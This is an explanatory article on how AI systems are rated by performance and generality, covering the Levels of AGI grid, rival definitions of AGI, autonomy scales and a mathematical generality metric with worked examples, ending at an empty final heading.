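# Measuring AI Systems by Performance and Generality: The Levels of AGI Grid and Progress Toward AGI

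## Why measure performance and generality separately?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive (non-physical) tasks. Researchers dispute the exact meaning and have no agreed way to tell how close a given system comes to it. Both performance and generality matter for measuring this. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at or above a stated standard. The best-known scheme for rating systems on both is Levels of AGI, a grid that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023 and last revised in September 2025.

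Performance and generality don't always go together, even in familiar machines. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else. The DeepMind grid classes calculator software as "No AI", but its examples of superhuman narrow systems include the chess program Stockfish. The first large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but "barely articulate", Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026).

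An average score would hide the difference between a specialist tool and a weak all-rounder. Suppose a test has ten tasks. The specialist beats 99% of people at one task and nobody at the other nine, while the all-rounder beats 10% of people at all ten. Their averages are almost the same, at 9.9 and 10. Performance and generality are not wholly independent, however, because counting the tasks a system can do requires a pass mark. The all-rounder passes all ten tasks if the mark is beating 5% of people, but none if it is beating half of them. The specialist passes one task in either case. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the grid, defines generality in this way, as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance.

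### Benchmarks, baselines and percentiles

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare systems. A raw score means little by itself, because 70% on an exam may be poor or excellent depending on how people do. Researchers therefore also want a human baseline, the scores of a sample of people on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, asks that the people work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

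A system's performance percentile is the percentage of people in the baseline sample whom it outperforms. A translation program that outperforms 150 out of 200 people is at the 75th percentile. The same program might be at the 20th percentile in a sample of professional translators, so a percentile is uninformative unless readers know who was in the sample.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in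 jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. This counts against Morris and colleagues' reading of the definition as stressing brain-like processes as well as abilities.

The term spread by another route. In 2001 or 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for systems as good as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about machines having minds. He also concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, and points to an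 earlier conference paper with a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree. The DeepMind grid, introduced more than a decade later, is based on the same distinction.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, which some researchers saw as a distraction from building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone with a more limited aim. The term was coined to mark breadth but has since come to imply extreme performance as well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who now use it mean superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, or else something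 like consciousness.

### Three definitions and what each leaves out

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not depend on how a system works inside, and economic value offers a possible way to measure progress. But Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They add that a system could be able to do valuable work yet never realise that value, because law or ethics keeps it out of use. The set of economically valuable tasks also changes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, note that when automation makes a task cheap, the task loses economic value and people turn to work that machines do not yet do. OpenAI has since become less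 specific. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is closer to ordinary usage, but leaves open which tasks and which people. Legg now divides the idea in two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most humans typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. To test whether a system had reached the goal, Legg would first give it a broad suite of typical tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and the system would pass only if they found none. This is a severe test of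 breadth, but it gives only a yes or no result, so it cannot describe a system that falls short.

A third definition rests on generality alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of that year were already AGI. They described five kinds of generality: the models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many sorts of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and take on a new task from a description or a few examples. They considered the last the most important, because it extends a system's range beyond the tasks its designers foresaw to any that a user can describe. They acknowledged that the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that people still recognise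 as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later machines are far faster and more reliable.

Morris and colleagues reply that unreliable breadth is not enough. A model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, is general but does not yet perform adequately. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar point against more recent claims that AGI has arrived in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). They argue that high scores across many benchmarks do not show that a system stays dependable when conditions change.

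The two camps disagree more about what "AGI" means than about the models of 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also considered performance, calling the models competent at new tasks and asking for "a multidimensional scorecard" instead of a single verdict. Both sides could accept the description "very broad, often unreliable". Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on whether the term requires breadth alone or also a certain level of performance. With separate measurements, both sides can agree on the description without first settling that question.

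### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues examined these three definitions, Gubrud's, and five other well-known formulations. One was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It has turned out to measure how easily people are fooled as much as anything about the machine: in an experiment that Johnson reports for the University of California, judges in 2025 took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. Another was the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a machine that really has a mind, for which nobody has an accepted test. The remaining formulations came from Murray Shanahan, who stressed the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can; Gary Marcus, who proposed five trials, among them understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Mustafa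 Suleyman, who would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make a million. From the nine they drew six principles:

1. Capabilities, not processes. What a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects.
2. Generality and performance. Every one of the nine stresses breadth to some degree, but some set no standard for how well the system must do.
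3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Most definitions already concern non-physical tasks, and robots lag behind software. Metacognition, which is knowing and managing one's own thinking, belongs because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance; it has to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help.
4. Potential, not deployment. A demonstration that a system can do the tasks should suffice, since requiring real use brings in legal, social and safety obstacles that are not technical.
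5. Ecological validity, which means that a test resembles real tasks that people value. Tests that are easy to automate may miss the skills people would want from an AGI.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Graded levels allow clear discussion of progress and policy along the way, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

### Where the principles are open to dispute

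Measuring what a system does but not how it does it conflicts with a lesson from psychology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues stress that the same behaviour can have very different causes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could also do so with new photographs, but this does not show that they could reason abstractly. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) that a large enough look-up table could in principle give every right answer at a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

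Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer this kind of criticism by saying that a test that passes the wrong systems should be amended. That works well for one of the critics' own examples. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which language models often matched people's final ratings of news sources, but gave confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence. Misplaced confidence is a behaviour, so a test of metacognition could catch it. But the objection still has some force, because any benchmark samples a few tasks and leaves testers to infer how a system would do on the rest. Knowing how the system gets its answers helps them judge whether that inference is safe. Morris and colleagues accept that research into the inner workings of models may one day supply useful measures of process.

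Pairing generality with performance is the least controversial of the six principles, but it assumes that one system can be more general than another. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Abilities can also trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. This is a good reason not to treat generality as a single underlying ability. Counting the tasks a system performs to a given standard does not require assuming that such an ability exists, but the count depends heavily on which tasks are included.

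The exclusion of physical tasks is harder to defend on the grounds given. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and the later "coffee test" asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. But the slow progress of robots is a poor reason to leave physical tasks out.

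A better reason is that intelligence does not require a body. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story and Will Conner disagreed in comments at Daily Nous. Story argued that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and motor control is a human cognitive ability, then requiring motor control is not a bias. Conner argued that people who require a body usually care about adapting to feedback from the environment, and that Hawking was an embodied person who acted in the world.

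Whether a system needs a body to develop some cognitive abilities is an empirical question, while whether physical tasks count toward its rating is a choice of scope. In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl regard embodiment as the next fundamental step toward AGI, and Morris and colleagues accept that it may prove necessary on some paths. For the rating, Morris and colleagues treat physical tasks as adding to a system's generality but not as required for AGI. This choice is workable, but a high rating on cognitive tasks cannot by itself support the claim that a machine could do most human jobs, because work such as cooking, nursing and building involves a great deal of manual labor.

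Narayanan and Kapoor pose the strongest challenge to the preference for potential over deployment. They agree that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. But they argue that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle. They add that nobody can know whether a system is even theoretically able to automate real work until AI is in wide use, because testers cannot convincingly recreate the messy conditions in which work happens.

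Morris and colleagues concede some of this. They note that a clumsy interface can make a system perform worse in practice than it is capable of, and they prefer benchmarks that approximate deployed performance over idealised performance. That preference follows from ecological validity but is in tension with the focus on potential, because the more closely a test copies real use, the more it also measures the interface, the users and the rules around the system. Focusing on potential still makes sense as a rule about evidence, since a capable system is no less capable if its owner never releases it. But a system's level then describes only what it did under test conditions, and forecasting its economic effects requires further evidence about adoption.

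One reason to define AGI as a path rather than an endpoint is that rival definitions can then be placed on one scale. Morris and colleagues put the systems that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind at the lowest level of general AI, and OpenAI's threshold near the top. Toner (2026) would rather drop the term AGI and name specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a human. Milestones are better for forecasting a particular change, because a level combines many abilities, and two systems at the same level may differ in the one that matters. Levels suit broad comparisons of systems, but they still require drawing a line somewhere. Morris and colleagues state how well a system must do on a task at each level, but leave open which tasks count and what share of them it must do that well.

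## How does the Levels of AGI grid classify a system?

The grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. Each cell has a name, such as "Expert Narrow AI" or "Competent AGI", and Morris and colleagues filled in example systems wherever they thought any existed. They call these placements approximate because there is not yet a standard set of tests to settle them. The examples are from 2023, and the 2025 revision did not replace them with newer systems.

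| Level | Performance needed | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None stated | Calculator software; compilers, which translate program code for a machine | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
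| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Detectors of abusive comments; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; the best language models at some tasks | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators, such as DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until 2025) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | Not yet achieved |
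| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

Level 0 is for programs that people do not regard as AI, regardless of performance. A calculator and Stockfish both outperform every human at their own tasks, but only the calculator is at Level 0. Classifying a program by what kind of thing it is fits badly with the principle of rating capabilities rather than processes. This matters little in practice, since nobody proposes a calculator as a candidate for AGI.

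Level 1 is defined relative to an unskilled human, while the percentiles for Level 2 and above are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a writing program is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 therefore covers a wide range of ability. A translation program that is far better than any beginner but worse than 55% of skilled translators is still at Level 1 (Emerging).

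Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, so the name "Emerging AGI", given to a lower level in the general column, is easy to misread. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also uses "AGI" for the Competent level, which it describes as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. That wording is slightly looser than the grid's, because the median skilled adult is usually better at a task than the median person.

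Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at Level 5, the grid's superhuman level, because it predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence better than the world's leading scientists. They add that a superintelligence might do things no person can do, such as communicate with animals, and that such tasks count as superhuman by definition. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence. They mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A system that outperformed every individual at nearly everything, but not such a group, would reach Level 5 without being a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues use the term.

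Level 4 was previously called "Virtuoso". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) used "Exceptional AGI" for the level they were preparing for, and Morris and colleagues adopted that name in September 2025 because they thought it described the capability better. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile, so both names refer to the same level.

### The rating rule

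A general system's rating is the highest level whose standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI, for example, must reach at least the 50th percentile on most tasks but may be Expert or even Superhuman at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

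The same models also appear in the narrow column, as Competent at a subset of tasks. One system can therefore occupy several cells, and a single label leaves out much of what the testers know. Morris, the grid's lead author, and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation state its mixture of levels. In the later paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this unevenness.

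The thresholds are hard to apply, even to one narrow task. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2 is an Expert Narrow AI because its images are better than most people can draw. Illegible lettering and hands with the wrong number of fingers keep it from Level 4. But under the table's definition, an Expert system must outperform 90% of people with the relevant skill, which is a higher standard than outperforming most people. Many people cannot draw, so doing better than them is little evidence of how DALL-E 2 compares with illustrators. They also think that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users do not know how to write the prompts that produce its best results.

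### What the rule leaves open

Morris and colleagues raise three questions without settling them: which tasks make up the test, what share of them a system must do at a given level, and whether any are compulsory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charter also leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on unstated choices about the people, the tasks and the test conditions, and that these choices largely determine whether a system qualifies.

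The paper that introduced the grid is inconsistent about what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. The rating rule uses "most", which in ordinary English can mean 51%. The section on testing lets testers assume that a system has reached a level if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark. A few lines later, the authors expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent. They hesitate to set a precise rule and mention 90% only as an example of one. They also write that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, which, taken strictly, would require a system to pass every such task.

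Suppose, as an invented example, that testers give a system 100 tasks. It at least matches an unskilled human on 98 of them and reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 92, the 90th on 61 and the 99th on 30. Each count includes the tasks in the counts after it, because a task done at the 99th percentile also meets every lower standard.

| What "most" means | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
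| Over half of tasks | Expert AGI | 61 tasks reach the 90th percentile, but only 30 reach the 99th |
| At least 90% | Competent AGI | 92 tasks reach the 50th percentile, but only 61 reach the 90th |
| At least 95% | Emerging AGI | 98 tasks match an unskilled human, but only 92 reach the 50th percentile |

The same results give three different ratings, and at 99% the system would not qualify for the general column. If the tasks are ranked from the system's best to its worst, a 90% rule rates the system by its 90th-best task, while a rule of over half rates it by its 51st-best. The larger the required share of tasks, the more the rating depends on the system's weaker ones. Someone who wants to know what a system can contribute may prefer a smaller share, while someone who plans to leave it in charge of varied work has reason to prefer a larger one.

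The example also shows why the two axes are not independent. The system matches the median skilled adult on 92% of the tasks but reaches the 99th percentile on only 30%. Generality in this grid is always the share of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen percentile, so raising that percentile can only lower the share or leave it unchanged.

A system can become more general, in this sense, without learning to do anything new. Suppose it improves from the 80th to the 95th percentile on 30 tasks it already did fairly well. Its coverage at the 90th percentile rises from 61% to 91%, and under a 90% rule it moves from Competent to Expert AGI. The grid records this as wider coverage at a higher standard, though most people would call it an improvement in performance.

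The choice of tasks can also change the rating. If the testers add ten tasks on which the same system does as well as an unskilled human but falls short of the median skilled adult, it reaches the 50th percentile on 92 of 110 tasks, or 84%. Under a 90% rule, its rating drops from Competent to Emerging.

If some tasks are compulsory, failing one could disqualify a system even if it passes the required share of tasks. The heading of the general column mentions learning new skills, but Morris and colleagues leave open whether a system must always pass tasks of that kind. If it must, and learning is among the eight tasks on which the example system falls below the 50th percentile, then the system is not a Competent AGI, however low the testers set the required share. Burnell and colleagues, whose later paper shares three authors with the grid paper, lean toward treating weaknesses this way. They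 divide cognition into ten broad faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and regard a score below the human median in even one of them as a significant weakness, because such a system will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They do not turn this into a rule for the grid's levels.

### Degrees of generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects that the grid divides systems into narrow and general with nothing between, although generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". The objection applies more to the columns than to the underlying definition, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower by any amount, but users of the grid see the columns. A system that reached the 90th percentile on 30 of 100 tasks and failed the rest would probably be an Expert Narrow AI, in the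 same cell as a program that only makes pictures.

Others have noticed the gap too. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds an "Intermediate state" to the grid between Competent Narrow AI and Competent AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose a separate scale, which starts at G.0, for a system that can do no task in any domain, and has five degrees above that. They apply it to four systems.

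| Degree | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one task, such as a single game, without being able to transfer the ability even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Operate successfully in domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
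| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5: Fully general AI system | Do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

This scale separates AlphaGo from a self-driving car, whereas both would count as narrow on the grid. The difference matters for governance, which is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's purpose. They argue that a specialised system mostly causes trouble within its own field, while a general one can spread risks across many. A regulator choosing between rules for one sector and rules for all sectors may care more about how many fields a system works in than about its percentile in each.

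However, the five degrees are no easier to measure. They set no performance threshold, so testers would have to decide what it takes to "master" a task or "operate successfully". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 but note that it needs human oversight to ensure its statements are accurate. If mastery required reliable answers, the model might not have mastered several domains, or even one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that the grid distinguishes systems by their minimum performance across tasks, while the five degrees distinguish them by how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are. The five degrees therefore need a performance threshold like the grid's, and the grid needs the number and variety of tasks to be specified.

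Domains are no easier to count than tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as a single domain, but another tester could split it into route planning, reading road signs and predicting what pedestrians will do. Without a list of domains, nobody can tell whether a system covers a majority of them, so the grid's first open question applies to domains too.

A system's generality level also depends on what share of a domain's tasks it must pass to master that domain, and on how its failures are distributed. The 100 tasks from the earlier example can be sorted into ten domains of ten tasks each. With the 50th percentile as the pass mark, the system fails eight tasks. If each failure is in a different domain and mastery requires passing every task, the system has mastered only two domains and is at G.3. If nine passes out of ten are enough, it has mastered all ten and is at G.4. It also reaches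 G.4 under the strict rule if all eight failures are in one domain, leaving nine mastered.

Five degrees may also be too few for the systems that people most want to compare. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Sonnet could use a computer and carry out longer sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences on their other scales, which cover autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of a system's goals. Their degrees of generality are useful for distinguishing systems that the grid classes simply as narrow. For general systems, reporting coverage at several percentiles would be more informative, because it would show gradual change within a degree and make clear which standard each figure uses.

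### Why autonomy has its own scale

A system's place on the grid depends only on its performance and generality. Morris and colleagues also describe six levels of autonomy, which concern how people and the system divide the work between them. People sometimes confuse these with the levels of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, describes the framework as tracing the progression of AI capability along an autonomy axis.

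| Autonomy level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything |
| 1: AI as a tool | A person fully controls the task and uses AI to automate routine parts |
| 2: AI as a consultant | AI takes on a substantial role, but only when a person asks it to |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | A person and the AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks |
| 4: AI as an expert | AI leads, while a person gives guidance and feedback or does parts of the work |
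| 5: AI as an agent | AI works with full autonomy |

The performance and autonomy scales both run from 0 to 5, but "Expert" means Level 3 on the performance scale and Level 4 on the autonomy scale. The scales are related because a system has to perform well enough before people can sensibly hand work over to it. Morris and colleagues expect the consultant role to become practical with either an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI. The general system can have a lower rating because its abilities are uneven, so it may already be Competent or Expert at the task on which someone consults it. They also think autonomy Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if a system has certain metacognitive and social skills, such as knowing when to ask a person for help.

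A system may be capable of a role without being the right choice for it. Morris and colleagues note that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will have reasons to drive unaided, whether to teach a learner, to take a driving test, for pleasure, or because bad weather has made the sensors unreliable. Similarly, an organisation could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant, or give it more freedom in some settings than in others, without changing its level on the grid.

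A less general system can also be more autonomous. Of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate, the Waymo car is the most autonomous. It is at the fourth of five degrees on their own autonomy scale, while ChatGPT-3.5, which is more general, is at the second. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch it and press an emergency off switch. Its examples at the observer level include Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. Lassiter and Bent report that Feng and colleagues argue that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability, and that tests of autonomy should therefore measure how much involvement a system requires from its user.

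That independence has a practical limit, since a designer can give a weak system more freedom than it can handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore assigns each capability level a maximum permitted level of autonomy. The maximum is A3 for agents that it compares to junior operators, which include some AI coding tools, and A4 for advanced coding agents. Within that limit, the capability rating informs the decision about how much autonomy to allow but does not determine it.

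## Can generality be expressed as a number?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their degrees of generality in words. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues propose a formula instead. A system with limited resources has to fail at some tasks, so they look at which tasks it fails. In their view, a system is general if it can do tasks of every kind up to some level of difficulty, while one that solves a few very hard tasks but fails at trivial ones is a specialist.

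*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator. People consider it general at multiplication, although it fails on numbers with too many digits. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, because it would fail at 3 × 5 but succeed at the harder 318 × 654.

### From a curve to a number

Testers start the calculation by giving each task a difficulty, h. They can base this on a feature of the task, such as the size of a maze or the noise in an image, or on how many people or systems fail it. They then plot the proportion of tasks the system solves at each difficulty, written ψ(h), against h to get an agent characteristic curve. The curve usually falls as difficulty increases, and the curves of two agents can cross. In an example in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014),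 one agent does worse than another at difficulty 3 but better at difficulty 7.

Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

This area has to be finite. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that, under some definitions of difficulty, every agent scores zero beyond a certain point. Multiple-choice tests don't meet this condition, because a system that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the answers right on average, however hard the questions are. Testers must therefore correct for guessing or limit the range of difficulty.

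Spread, written S, measures how scattered the successes are over the range of difficulty:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

The integral in this formula weights each success by its difficulty, so it grows as successes shift toward harder tasks. For a given capability Ψ, the integral is smallest when the system solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it. Its value is then Ψ²/2, and the spread is zero. In any other pattern with the same capability, the system fails some easier tasks and solves some harder ones instead, so the spread is greater than zero. Generality is the reciprocal of the spread, 1/S.

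Three invented agents show how this works on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability Ψ | ∫ h ψ(h) dh | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy | Half at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Inverted | None up to difficulty 5, all from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

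All three agents have the same capability, and on a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty they would get the same average score. But someone who knows how hard a new task is can predict whether the steady agent will solve it. This doesn't work for the patchy agent, which has a 50% chance at every difficulty. To compare tests that use different scales of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also calculate a normalised generality, which is +1 for the steady pattern, 0 for the patchy one and −1 for the inverted one.

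Generality does not measure how difficult a task a system can solve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond also has infinite generality, and even an agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero. Generality is therefore useful only alongside capability.

### Why low variance is not enough

A simpler measure of generality would be the variance of a system's scores across tasks, where lower variance means a more general system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an invented example in which this measure ranks two agents in the opposite order. Each agent attempts six tasks of four items each, and gets each item right or wrong. Both agents get 15 of the 24 items right, an average of 0.625.

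Agent A gets two or three of the four items right on every task, so the variance of its scores is 0.016. Agent B gets all four right on three tasks, three right on another and none right on the remaining two, so its variance is 0.203. By this measure, Agent A is much more general.

Taking difficulty into account reverses the order. Agent B does consistently well on easy items, and its success falls sharply as they get harder. Agent A is about equally unreliable at every difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also sort the same 24 items into four subject areas, and Agent A fails every item in one of them, including the easy ones. This gap did not show up in the variance across tasks because each task mixed items from several areas.

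Counting the tasks each agent passes does not show which is more general either, because Agent A passes more tasks if passing requires getting half the items right, while Agent B passes more if it requires three-quarters.

Variance is a reasonable measure when the scores share a meaningful scale, as percentiles do. Suppose the difficulty of a result is the percentage of people a system must beat to achieve it. The agent characteristic curve then shows the system's coverage at every percentile. The system's capability is its average percentile across tasks, and its spread is the standard deviation of those percentiles.

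Spread distinguishes the specialist that beats 99% of people at one task in ten from the all-rounder that beats 10% of people at all ten. Their capabilities are almost equal, but the specialist's spread is 29.7 and the all-rounder's is zero. The all-rounder is perfectly general but weak at every task, with a capability of only 10 out of a possible 100.

### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the formula to results from a wide range of experiments. The table gives the average normalised generality in each experiment and its correlation with capability.

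| Test | Subjects | Basis of difficulty | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, 6 types of neural network | Amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
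| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying iris flowers | The same 419 programs | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems, with a human reference | Comparison with the human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems and the human reference | Rank among the players | 0.83 | −0.17 |
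| General video game competition | 23 AI systems | Rank among the systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Rank among the orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate cognition tests | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Comparison with a reference distribution | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The letter series, in which the solver finds missing letters, provide a clear case of specialisation. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable because they solved some difficult series of that kind. But they failed at series with other, simple patterns, and were less general than most of the people tested. In the maze test, 13% of the people had a generality below zero, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes.

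Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The image test supports this, since people had the highest capability and generality. But in a separate comparison on simple learning problems, basic learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Most of these experiments also cover only one kind of task, so they provide little evidence about who is more general across cognition as a whole.

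A negative correlation between capability and generality would suggest a trade-off between them. Only one of the two analyses of the iris data shows a substantial negative correlation, so there is little sign of a trade-off. The image test shows a strong positive correlation, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the narrow range of difficulty may have produced it, so it is weak evidence that more capable systems are also more general. They also analysed two computer chess championships, but their text and summary table contradict each other about which group of programs was more general.

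Low generality can have two explanations. The rats' success depended only slightly on how many odours they had to remember. This may be because they were good with some odours and bad with others, or because the number of odours isn't what makes the task hard.

A high generality score can result partly from the way it is measured. In the tests based on rank, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned each task into a series of pass marks, with higher marks counting as more difficult. Any system that passes a high mark on a task also passes all the lower ones, so its successes automatically fall at the easy end. The averages of 0.74 and above in those tests are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.31 for mazes.

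### Difficulty for whom?

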